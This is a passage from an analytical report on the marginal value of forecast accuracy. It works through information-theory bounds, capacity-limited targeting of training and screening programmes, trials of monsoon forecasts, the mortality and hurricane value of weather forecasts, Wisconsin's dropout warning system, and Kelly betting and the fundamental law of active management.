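A player who knows nothing about the string can guess 11111 every time. The output is then 00000 if the computer picked either 11111 or 00000, which has probability 2/32, and each of the other 30 strings has probability 1/32. This reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. If the player sees the first digit and copies it into the guess, the chance of being right doubles, and it doubles again with each further digit. The table gives this report's own calculations.

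| Digits seen | Chance of a correct guess | Bits of entropy left | Reduction from the latest digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | – |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.83 |

Each digit is one bit of information and reduces entropy by more than the one before, so returns to information increase all the way to perfect knowledge. The fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits.

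These results are consistent with the bound. The blind term B is 1 bit in this game, because a blind player could achieve that reduction if the computer were choosing only between 00000 and 11111. Guessing 11111 would then always produce 00000. With four digits, the bound allows a reduction of up to 5 bits, but the player achieves only 2.17. The first few digits leave the player far below the limit, and the last one makes up most of the difference. The theorem caps the total reduction but does not determine how much each bit contributes.

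The unit used to measure accuracy matters here, as it did for the farmer. If the player wins $32 for a correct guess, the expected winnings are $1 with no digits known, and $2, $4, $8, $16 and $32 with one to five digits known. Each extra bit is worth twice as much as the one before, while each extra percentage point in the chance of a correct guess is always worth 32 cents.

#### What one observed bit can unlock

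Researchers have asked how much optimisation an agent can gain from observing one bit. They measure optimisation by imagining that the agent is given a random goal and counting how many bits about that goal an onlooker could infer from the outcome. An agent with no influence scores zero. One conjecture was that observing n more bits could add at most n bits of optimisation.

One counterexample is a machine that outputs any million-bit message the agent chooses if the agent also enters a random 50-bit password, and outputs zeros otherwise. An agent that has to guess the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of success, so it controls roughly a billionth of a bit of the output on average, while an agent that has seen the password controls all million bits. Touchette and Lloyd's bound allows such jumps because its blind term covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password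 is already certain.

It's unclear how often the world works like this. People design locks so that a short key has a large effect, but most of nature doesn't seem to have such keys. One possible exception is the catalyst for making ammonia, which takes very few bits to name and made it possible to mass-produce fertiliser and explosives. But chemists needed many experiments to find it, and what they learned about nature can be reused indefinitely. A forecast of one event is more like the password, and is very useful only if someone already has a machine that can act on it.

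### A fixed number of places

Capacity limits a forecast's value even when the remedy works. Suppose a city has 1,000 jobseekers and 100 places on a training course. The course raises some people's earnings but lowers others' by delaying their search for work. Its benefits follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of $1,000. The city forecasts each person's benefit and offers the places to those with the highest forecasts.

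Let γ be the correlation between forecast and benefit. Then γ² is the share of variance explained, often written R². If each forecast equals the average benefit among people who receive that forecast, the forecasts are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of γσ. As γ rises from 0 (useless forecasts) to 1 (perfect forecasts), the forecasts go from zero for everyone to as widely spread as the benefits.

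Let α be the share of people the city can treat, and z the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the top α of a normal distribution. A person whose forecast is t standard deviations above the mean can expect a benefit of γσt, and the city treats everyone with t above z. Adding up these benefits and dividing by the whole population gives

value per person = γσ ∫ t φ(t) dt (from z to infinity) = γσφ(z)

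where φ is the normal density. The integral is simple because tφ(t) is the derivative of −φ(t). When the city treats 10% of people, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.175. When it treats 20%, z is 0.84 and φ(z) is 0.280. The table gives the total benefit for the 1,000 jobseekers (own calculations).

| Variance explained | Correlation | 100 places | 200 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | $17,500 | $28,000 |
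| 25% | 0.5 | $87,700 | $140,000 |
| 64% | 0.8 | $140,400 | $224,000 |
| 100% | 1.0 | $175,500 | $280,000 |

Value is proportional to the correlation, and so to the square root of the variance explained. Returns to explaining more variance therefore diminish steeply. Explaining the first 25% yields half the value of perfect prediction, so a city that already explains that much can at most double its results by forecasting better.

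Doubling the number of places multiplies the total benefit by only about 1.6, because the next 100 people have lower forecasts than the first 100. To get the same improvement from accuracy alone, the city would have to raise the share of variance its forecasts explain from 25% to about 64%. With its current forecasts, treating 31% of jobseekers would do as much good as treating 10% with perfect forecasts.

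The case for more places is stronger if most people benefit. Suppose the average benefit is $1,000 instead of zero. Choosing 100 people at random would produce a total benefit of $100,000, and perfect forecasts would increase this to $275,500. With 200 places and forecasts that explain only 25% of the variance, the total would be $340,000 (own calculations).

#### When a few cases matter most

These results depend on benefits being normally distributed, which makes extreme benefits rare and not very extreme. In other kinds of selection, such as choosing start-ups to invest in, a few candidates may account for most of the value. Suppose the logarithm of the benefit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, so that the top 1% of candidates account for 37% of the total benefit, and an investor can back 1% of candidates. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the log of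 the benefit, the investor gets about 9 times as much as by choosing at random. This rises to 23 times with a correlation of 0.8 and 37 times with perfect forecasts (own calculations).

Returns to the correlation now increase, and greater accuracy is also worth more relative to greater capacity. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the number of investments from 1% to 2% of candidates multiplies the total benefit by about 1.6. Raising the explained share of variance in the log benefit from 25% to about 40% would have the same effect. With normal benefits, the same doubling multiplies the total by 1.8, and matching it would require raising the variance explained from 25% to about 83%. Fixed capacity is therefore weaker evidence for diminishing returns when the task is to find a few exceptional cases.

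### More accuracy or more places

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, generalized this comparison as the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from a small expansion in access divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. A ratio of 3 means that treating one more percentage point of the population does three times as much good as raising the correlation by 0.01. A planner should then expand access unless doing so costs more than three times as much as improving the forecasts.

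In Perdomo's linear model, benefits are normally distributed with a positive mean μ, and the value formula gains a term for the benefit of treating people at random:

value per person = αμ + γσφ(z)

When places are scarce and μ is small compared with σ, the ratio is roughly γ/α, because an extra place goes to someone with a high forecast, who gains a lot, whereas better accuracy helps only through the small share α of people who get places. Accuracy therefore becomes less valuable relative to another place as places become scarcer.

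For the city with 100 places and a correlation of 0.5, γ/α is 5, but the exact ratio is about 3.7. Ten more places would add about $6,400, and a 0.01 increase in correlation would add about $1,750 (own calculations with a mean of zero). With places for only 1% of jobseekers, the exact ratio would be about 44. Perdomo also finds that access and prediction should increase together in this model. If each costs a fixed amount per step, the efficient share of people to treat is proportional to the correlation.

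Perdomo argues that improving such forecasts usually means measuring more about each person, since large programmes already have records on many people. Wisconsin's school warning system, for instance, has about 40 pieces of information on each of more than 300,000 pupils. New measurements cost money and reduce privacy, and Perdomo counts both as drawbacks of pursuing accuracy.

#### Yes-or-no outcomes

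Many programmes aim at a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a pupil graduates on time. Perdomo represents this with a probit model, in which a person benefits if a hidden, normally distributed score is above a threshold. The ratio is then roughly

√(1 − R²) / α^(1/(1 − R²))

where R² is the share of variance in the hidden score that the forecast explains. The power of α is greater than 1, so the ratio grows faster than in the linear model as places become scarcer. Perdomo concludes that prediction is worth even less, relative to access, when outcomes are yes or no.

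This conclusion may not hold for programmes of ordinary size, because the short formula leaves out constants and slower-growing terms and applies when α is very small. Suppose 5% of people would benefit, the forecast explains 25% of the variance and there are places for 1%. The short formula gives a ratio of about 400, but a direct calculation from the model gives about 27. That still strongly favours more places, but it is lower than the 44 in the linear model (own calculations). If the forecast explains only 1% of the variance, the probit ratio is about 20 and the linear ratio about 9, so Perdomo's ordering holds in that case.

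Perdomo states three limits on these results. They apply only to treatments that help most of their potential recipients. With an invasive medical examination, for example, a good forecast also protects people whom the examination would harm. The results also assume that the planner knows the costs of both options and can forecast how much a person would gain from treatment. Forecasting this gain is harder than forecasting how the person will fare, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the treatment.

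The ratio compares small steps from a programme's current position, so it doesn't imply that accuracy stops being useful. Perdomo notes that the best possible programme would predict perfectly and treat everyone who would benefit.

### Finding the worst-off

Some programmes aim to find the people in greatest need instead of those who would gain most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) measures such a programme's success by the share of the worst-off it screens. The worst-off make up a fraction β of the population, and the programme can screen a fraction α. Screening someone who does not need help uses up a place but does no other harm.

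They found that small gains in accuracy matter most either when the forecasts explain almost nothing or when they are nearly perfect and capacity equals need (α = β). They call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". The table shows this pattern for a programme that can screen 20% of people and is looking for the worst-off 20% (own calculations from their model).

| Rise in variance explained | Share of the worst-off found | Gain in percentage points |
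|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 10% | From 20% to 34% | 14 |
| From 25% to 35% | From 44% to 49% | 5 |
| From 90% to 100% | From 82% to 100% | 18 |

The last gain is large because the programme has no places to spare. Each place that goes to someone just above the line leaves out someone just below it, and only very accurate forecasts can tell the two apart. If the programme could screen 30% of people, the spare places would cover most of those left out in this way.

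Between the extremes, expanding capacity usually helps more than improving predictions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 15% and 85%, the worst-off are between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme can screen no more people than there are in that group. In the table's example, where R² is 25%, raising it by 20 percentage points would increase the share of the worst-off found from 44% to 54%. Screening another 20% of the population instead would increase that share to 69% (own calculations).

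The difference is greatest when capacity is far below need. If the programme can screen only 1% of people and its forecasts explain 25% of the variance, about 71% of its places go to the worst-off, so it finds 3.6% of them. Perfect forecasts would raise the 3.6% to 5%, while doubling the number of places instead would raise it to 6.6% (own calculations).

These results also depend on the unit of accuracy. Perdomo's earlier paper measures improvements in correlation, while this one measures them in R². Near zero, the share found rises in proportion to the correlation, so the value of the "first mile" is finite per unit of correlation but unlimited per unit of R². The "last mile" effect remains when accuracy is measured by correlation, but not when it is measured in bits. A perfect forecast of a continuous quantity such as income contains infinitely many bits, so the value per bit falls towards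 zero (own calculations).

#### Jobseekers in Germany

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the theory on German labour-market records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how long a newly registered jobseeker would stay out of work, and tested it on spells from 2015. The model explained 15% of the variance, which they consider typical for such predictions.

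German law counts someone as long-term unemployed after a year without work, and about 15% of the spells lasted that long. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. An employment office would have to screen roughly 40% of all jobseekers to find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, about 25 percentage points more than the initial 15%.

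The team then compared raising R² by 10 percentage points with screening another 10% of jobseekers. With the trained model, the extra screening helped more over a wide range of capacities. When they replaced the model with random selection, raising R² helped more if the office could screen at least 10% of jobseekers, and extra screening helped more below that level.

A four-level decision tree, small enough to print on one sheet of paper, had an R² 5% lower than the full model's and found 1% to 8% fewer of the high-risk jobseekers, depending on screening capacity. An office could make up for this by screening more people, so the simpler tree may be the better choice if the extra caseworker time costs less than building and running the complex model.

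For this comparison, the researchers simulated better forecasts by using the true outcomes to shrink all the model's errors by the same proportion. Real improvements may be less even, and the full model's advantage over the tree was greater for some jobseekers, notably those with longer spells. The study also counts the people screening identifies without measuring whether they are helped. If the support that follows screening hardly shortens unemployment, neither better forecasts nor more screening will do much good, just as a flood warning is worthless to an owner whose crew can save only 10% of the stock.

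## Field trials and outcome records

Some studies of real decisions compare people who have a forecast with people who have none, which gives the forecast's average value. Others estimate how much a further gain in accuracy would add, and only these bear on diminishing returns. The two values can differ greatly. For example, a researcher who compared ore assayers who had a hundred readings with assayers who had none would find a large benefit, but wouldn't learn that the last few readings added almost nothing.

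### Farmers with and without a forecast

The monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain to the southern Indian state of Telangana, and its start date varies widely, according to *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Farmers there have 1 hectare of land on average, and they must decide what to plant and how much to spend before they know when the rain will come. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forecast helps by randomly assigning 250 villages to receive a forecast of the monsoon's start, an offer of weather insurance, or neither (*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*).

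The Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre, issued the forecast about 40 days before the monsoon. J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials on poverty, reports that the forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years and in about 73% of years in a fifty-year back-test. A forecast that is right 73% of the time would be right ten years in a row only about 4% of the time (own calculation), so either the forecast had improved or its recent record was lucky.

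*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* separates farmers for whom the forecast was better than they expected from those for whom it was worse. After good news, farmers cultivated more land, spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser, and did less business outside farming. Their farm profits rose if they escaped flooding. After bad news, farmers cultivated less land, made less profit from farming and did more business outside it. Moving from farming to other work is a sensible response to a poor season, so the fall in farm profits doesn't mean that the forecast harmed them.

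The forecast raised an index of welfare by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average household from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The forecast group had 497 households in 100 villages, according to J-PAL. In a simple comparison of two groups of 500 households, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.06 standard deviations about a third of the time (own calculations). This calculation leaves out adjustment for households' earlier circumstances, which can make a trial more precise, and the grouping of households by village, which can make it less precise. The evidence that the forecast changed what farmers did is therefore probably stronger than the evidence that it raised overall welfare.

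These farmers could respond to the forecast in many ways. In a revised version of the paper, Burlig and colleagues list changes in cultivated area, choice of crop, spending on inputs and off-farm business, and find that the forecast also changed farmers' beliefs about the season. Lack of control over the weather therefore limited the forecast's value more than lack of options did. Farmers could not make the rain come earlier, and knowing when it would start did not protect a farmer who planted more land and then lost the crop to a flood. A small plot also limits how much even a perfect forecast can add.

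The trial measures average value. It tested one forecasting system with one level of accuracy, so it can't show whether a hit rate of 85% would be worth much more to these farmers than 73%. The contrast between good and bad news doesn't help, because it comes from the farmers' expectations and not from differences in accuracy. A trial that measures marginal value would have to give some villages a more accurate forecast than others.

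### What smaller errors are worth

Forecasts are more accurate on some days than others, and researchers can use those differences to estimate the marginal value of accuracy. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) did this with twelve years of US weather forecasts and records of every death in the country.

"Fatal Errors: The Mortality Value of Accurate Weather Forecasts" shows that more accurate forecasts reduce deaths if and only if the risk of death is convex in the forecast error. Roughly, this means that errors in one direction cause more deaths than equal errors in the other direction prevent. For example, a town's forecasts for cold days might be 4 degrees too warm half the time and 4 degrees too cold the other half. If each forecast that is too warm causes ten extra deaths, and each one that is too cold prevents ten because people take extra care, perfect forecasts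 would save nobody on average. If the forecasts that are too cold prevent no deaths, perfect forecasts would save an average of five lives per cold day.

The American data look like the second case. Forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, while forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them. Shrader and colleagues estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year, up from 1,700 in a 2022 version of their paper. More than two million Americans die each year, so either figure is about a tenth of one per cent of deaths or less. The total is large only because the same forecasts reach the whole country every day.

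Shrader and colleagues also estimate that the public would be willing to pay $112 billion for this improvement over the rest of the century. They compare this with the National Weather Service's budget of about $1 billion a year. The $112 billion is much less than the value of the lives alone would suggest. The 2022 version valued 1,700 lives at $16 billion a year, and at that rate 2,200 lives would be worth about $21 billion. Even with future years discounted at 7%, the total would be nearly $300 billion by 2100 (own calculations). The lower figure accounts for the cost of responding to forecasts, which probably explains much of the difference.

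This is an estimate of the gain from improving on today's accuracy, so it bears on marginal value. But it covers only one improvement, so it can't show whether the next would be worth less. That depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of an error. The table gives the share of all avoidable harm that disappears as errors shrink, under two simple assumptions (own calculations).

| Cut in the size of errors | If harm is proportional to the error | If harm is proportional to its square |
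|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 50% more accurate means errors half the size, then eliminating the remaining error would save another 2,200 lives a year, assuming deaths rise in proportion to the size of the error. If deaths instead rise with the square of the error, it would save only about 730. The finding that forecasts that are too mild increase deaths, while forecasts that are too extreme don't, is compatible with both assumptions, because it doesn't show how quickly deaths rise as forecasts become too mild.

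*Fatal Errors* has no randomised groups, so its estimates are reliable only if, for a given day's actual weather, the forecast error is unrelated to other causes of death. The estimates also average over people who follow the forecast closely and people who never see it. They are therefore a reasonable guide to how better forecasts would affect the public at current levels of use, but they can't be used to work out how much more the same forecasts would achieve if everyone used them. Capacity is rarely a constraint here, since millions of people can stay indoors or postpone a journey without preventing others from doing the same.

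#### Hurricanes

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, derive a formula for marginal value and estimate it from outcomes. The version revised in February 2026 covers the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They rebuilt the official forecasts for the three days before each landfall, using 1,000 simulated storms each time. This gave them a predicted wind speed for each county and the standard deviation of the forecast, which measures its uncertainty. They compared the forecasts with what happened in 95,263 county-hurricane pairs.

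Counties with higher forecast wind speeds received more federal money for emergency protection, which included evacuations, temporary levees and generators. Counties with a forecast above 30 metres per second received $36 million more than counties with a forecast below 5, while those with a forecast of 20 to 25 received only about $4 million more.

Among counties with similar actual wind and rain, forecasts that underestimated wind speed by 4 to 6 metres per second added $47 million to a county's damage. Underestimates of 8 to 10 metres per second added more than $220 million, though errors that large occurred in only 1.7% of cases. Forecasts that were too high led to slightly less damage, but may have caused people to spend too much on protection.

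Much of that protection is invisible to researchers, who have no record of who boarded up windows or left town. Molina and Rudik's formula avoids the problem. If people already choose the level of protection that minimises their expected total cost, adjusting it to a slightly more precise forecast saves almost nothing, for the same reason as in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. What remains is the direct effect of smaller errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error and β the extra damage and recovery cost for each unit of squared error. If errors are normally distributed and unbiased, the average squared error is σ², which changes by 2σ for each unit change in σ. Therefore

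marginal value of a smaller σ = 2σβ

The estimate of β is $5.5 million (standard error $1.7 million) in counties with hurricane-force winds and indistinguishable from zero in other counties. At the average σ of 1.4 metres per second, reducing σ is worth about $15 million per metre per second for each county and hurricane. The 95% confidence interval is about $6 million to $25 million (own calculation).

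If β stays the same as forecasts improve, returns diminish when accuracy is measured by σ. Halving σ from 1.4 to 0.7 would save a county about $8.1 million per hurricane, and going from 0.7 to a perfect forecast would save only $2.7 million more. Returns would be constant when accuracy is measured by squared error. They would diminish fastest when it is measured in bits, because each halving of σ provides one more bit about the wind speed but saves a quarter as much as the previous halving (own calculations).

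The formula doesn't prove that β is constant, and the damage estimates are only a rough check. If damage grew with the square of the error, an underestimate of 9 metres per second would cost about 3.2 times as much as one of 5. The estimates for the ranges around those two figures differ by a factor of about 4.7 (own calculations). Large errors therefore seem at least as costly as the formula with a constant β implies, and improvements that remove them should be worth the most. However, these estimates are imprecise. The 2022 version of Molina and Rudik's paper concluded that the value of hurricane information "has increasing returns", which in the later formula would require β to rise faster than σ falls. The 2026 version instead notes that an improvement tends to be worth more when the forecast is more uncertain to begin with.

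#### Benefits against costs

Diminishing returns can still far exceed the cost of further improvement. Before 2007, errors in forecasts of hurricane wind speed fell by about 0.4% a year. Congress then ordered a programme to improve the forecasts, and errors began to fall by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress reduced the total cost of later hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. That saving from one average hurricane is about eight times the programme's 2009 to 2019 budget of about $250 million (own calculation; the paper's figure is "more than ten times").

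That comparison probably makes the programme look better than it is. Molina and Rudik attribute the progress to better remote sensing, direct observation, modelling and use of data, and a hurricane forecasting budget may not include the full cost of satellites and aircraft. Their estimate of the benefit also varies between versions. They put the saving since 2009 at 5% in the 2022 version, at 19% and $5 billion per hurricane in December 2023, and at 23% and $2 billion in another revision. The estimated benefits far exceed the programme's budget in every version, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

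Surveys give a much lower value. Molina and Rudik cite studies in which households in at-risk areas valued recent improvements at about $300 million a year in total. Savings of $2 billion on each of the 26 hurricanes after 2007 come to about $3.5 billion a year (own calculation). One possible reason for the gap is that insurers and the federal government pay for much of the damage, so households would keep only part of the savings.

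The formula assumes that people choose protection well and know how accurate the forecast is, but a fully insured owner has less reason to board up the windows, and a better forecast may not change that. The spending records also lack dates for individual requests and pieces of work, so some of the money classed as protection may have paid for rescues after landfall.

Limited ability to prevent damage reduces the value of hurricane forecasts more than a shortage of federal money does. The 31 hurricanes caused $377 billion of damage, while recorded federal spending on protection was about $8 billion. About 18% of that spending went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 metres per second. Using a perfect forecast to redirect all of that 18% would save about $1.4 billion, so most of the benefit has to come from preventing damage (own calculations). Some measures, such as temporary levees,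 need several days' notice. Molina and Rudik think machine learning shows promise for earlier forecasts, which could make more of these measures possible even if the forecasts were no more accurate.

### Predicting dropouts and preventing them

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored middle school pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time. Its predictions were good, but the help that followed them was uncertain. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with their later graduation records.

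Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. When a pupil who graduated on time was paired with one who did not, the system gave the on-time graduate the better score about 80% of the time. It was poorly calibrated, because it consistently understated the chance of graduating on time. Perdomo and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since schools used the scores to rank pupils and the ranking was sound.

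The error differed between groups, though, which could affect who got help. Among pupils whose true chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had a score of about 35% and non-White pupils about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils with the same risk.

#### What the label changed

The team estimated the effect on graduation by comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These pupils had nearly the same score, but only those below it received the high-risk label, so any jump in graduation at the cutoff should come from how schools responded to the label.

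Labeling pupils high risk rather than moderate risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Labeling them moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These results don't establish whether the labels worked. An effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But that estimate used only the 1,888 pupils closest to the cutoff between moderate and high risk. With a sample that small, the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it (own calculation).

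This design tests whether extra attention from the school helps. Pupils on the two sides of the cutoff have almost the same risk, so the label adds no real information about them. The design therefore measures neither the average value of the prediction system nor the marginal value of accuracy.

Randomised trials of similar systems come closer to measuring average value. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, in which about half of the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most pupils to graduation.

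#### A less accurate prediction

Perdomo and colleagues also examined how much difference the extra accuracy of individual scores made. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local income. Each model then picked out the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the other model's group.

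They argue that this difference would not matter to a programme that raised each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points. Both groups have plenty of room for improvement, so 100 places would produce five more graduates with either model. On this assumption, even perfect prediction would produce no more graduates than the school-level model.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose instead that, of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, the programme enables one in ten to do so. Using the school-level model to assign 100 places would then produce 3.2 more on-time graduates, and using the full model would produce 3.9. Perfect prediction would produce about 9, because nearly all the places would go to pupils who needed them (own calculations from the state's 90% graduation rate). The simpler model could also turn out to be better. Pupils in its group had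 better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating.

A warning about one pupil may lead to tutoring or counselling, but school-level predictions can also justify smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), an American news outlet, that the school-level approach was "much more actionable". Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test data were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating on time.

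Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of help that reliably changes pupils' lives, which is a limit on control. Wisconsin's dropouts are also unusually easy to locate, since five of more than 500 schools account for 10% of them. The researchers warn against applying the results to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### When a good forecast changes nothing

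An accurate forecast of a preventable loss doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In Wisconsin, about two-thirds of school districts logged on to see pupils' risk scores at least once a year. A district could download all its scores in one visit, so logins don't measure how much schools used them. The state advised schools to start with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state did not prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did. So if the high-risk labels had no effect, researchers couldn't tell whether schools ignored them or tried to help and failed. The same paper cites an argument that officials may disregard predictions built around priorities they don't share.

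Recent estimates attribute roughly 60% of hurricane damage to flooding, yet Molina and Rudik find that rainfall forecasts have little effect on federal spending on hurricane protection. They suggest that officials and the public have learned to judge storms by the five hurricane categories, which depend only on wind speed. If so, better rainfall forecasts may do little good until officials pay attention to the ones they already have.

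The monsoon trial has better evidence of trust. Its registration, *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, 2025), describes offering to sell villagers the forecast, which let the researchers measure how much they would pay. The offer was assigned at random, so a simple comparison of villages measures the effect of access to a forecast, including on any households that turned it down. The effect on those who used it could be larger.

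Trust in forecasts may depend on their accuracy. Molina and Rudik find that federal spending responds to a hurricane forecast's uncertainty as well as its predicted wind speed, and they warn that repeated exaggeration could make people less willing to follow later warnings. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, ran an experiment on how farmers use probabilistic forecasts and form beliefs about their accuracy.

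If better accuracy attracts more users, total returns to accuracy can increase even where the returns to each user do not. For the farmer choosing between millet, rice and a mixture, raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% increased the forecast's value from 0.20 to 0.475, a factor of 2.4. If the same improvement also raised the share of farmers who follow the forecast from 40% to 60%, its average value across all farmers would rise from 0.08 to 0.285, a factor of 3.6 (own calculations). A trial that gave villages forecasts of different quality over several seasons could measure both effects, because farmers would have time to learn which forecasts to trust.

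## Evidence from financial and prediction markets

Markets offer the best conditions for turning a small accuracy edge into a large gain, because a trader can apply the same skill to thousands of bets and stake the winnings from one bet on the next. A farmer, by contrast, plants once a year, and a good harvest doesn't make next year's forecast any more useful.

### Compounding a small edge

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire while others are still taking bets at even money. The two teams are equally good. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything and doubles their money each time.

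Suppose instead that the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Staking everything still gives the highest average outcome, but that average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and a gambler who carries on will eventually go broke. Kelly's gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of their current capital, so a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. In the long run a share q of the bets are wins, and the growth rate in doublings per bet is

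G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f)

This is highest when f = q − p. Then 1 + f equals 2q and 1 − f equals 2p, which gives

G = 1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p

The gambler lacks one bit of information about the result before the message arrives and −q log₂ q − p log₂ p bits afterwards. The best growth rate therefore equals the number of bits the forecast supplies. Kelly proved the same for any number of outcomes at fair odds, meaning odds that match the true probabilities. If the odds aren't fair and the house takes no cut, the gambler's money grows faster, and the forecast adds the same number of bits to the growth rate. The table applies the formula to several hit rates (own calculations).

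| Hit rate | Share of capital staked | Bits per bet | Bets needed to double capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.00029 | 3,466 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.119 | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.531 | 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A hit rate of 51% typically multiplies capital about 7.4 times after 10,000 bets. A hit rate of 55% is five times as far above chance but provides 25 times as many bits of information. In theory, it would turn $1 into more than $10²¹ after the same number of bets, which is far more money than exists. Returns to accuracy are therefore constant when accuracy is measured in bits, but increase steeply when it is measured by hit rate.

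The growth rate is a long-run average, and 10,000 bets are not many for such a small edge. About one in six gamblers with a 51% hit rate would still have lost money by the end. Overestimating the edge is more dangerous than bad luck. A gambler who is right 51% of the time but believes it is 52% stakes 4% of their capital instead of 2%, and their capital doesn't grow. One who believes it is 53% typically loses more than 99% of their money over the 10,000 bets (own calculations).

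Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. Without reinvestment his money cannot grow exponentially, so he should maximise his expected profit on each bet. At even money, that profit is 2 cents with a 51% hit rate and 10 cents with 55%. Each extra percentage point in the hit rate adds the same profit, and each extra bit of information adds less than the last (own calculations).

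### Many independent bets

Investors often judge a fund manager by the information ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed what he called the fundamental law of active management. As *Active Risk and Information Ratio* states it,

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information coefficient measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and actual returns. For even-money bets with a hit rate of q, it is 2q − 1, or 0.02 when q is 51%. Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of independent bets, while the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The ratio of expected profit to that variation therefore grows with the square root of the number of bets.

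With even-money bets of a fixed size, someone who is right 51% of the time has about a 58% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 98% chance after 10,000. Someone who is right 55% of the time has an 84% chance after 100 bets, and the 51% forecaster needs 2,500 bets to match that (own calculations). The second forecaster's edge over chance is five times as large, which has the same effect as making 25 times as many bets. The information ratio likewise grows with the square root of the number of bets, so doubling the bets raises it by only 41%, although it doubles the total growth of a gambler who reinvests.

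Grinold's law also treats skill as constant. A model that predicts share prices well in calm months may fail on every share at once in a crisis. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes calculating the information ratio by dividing the average information coefficient by its standard deviation over time, which captures such swings. If the coefficient averages 0.02 but a manager's true skill varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.04, the monthly ratio cannot exceed 0.5, however many bets the manager makes, whereas Grinold's law would give 2 for 10,000 bets a month (own calculations).

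Michaud, Esch and Michaud, in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, object that investors use the law to justify adding securities or trading more often when they have only rough estimates of expected returns. Their simulations suggest that many such uses of the law are unreliable and can be counterproductive. An extra bet adds breadth only if the forecast behind it contains some information.

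### Where the winnings come from

A trader who beats the market wins money from other traders, who have a limited amount to lose. Kelly pointed out that in pool betting, where the winners share all the money staked, repeated bets on an underpriced outcome reduce its odds. He thought the same feedback probably operates in the stock market.

Suppose other people have staked $500 on each of two horses, and the track takes no cut. A forecaster bets last and picks the right horse with probability q. The more the forecaster stakes, the more of the winning pool is their own money. The table shows the stake that maximizes expected profit (own calculations).

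| Hit rate | Best stake | Expected profit per race |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $10 | $0.10 |
| 55% | $53 | $2.51 |
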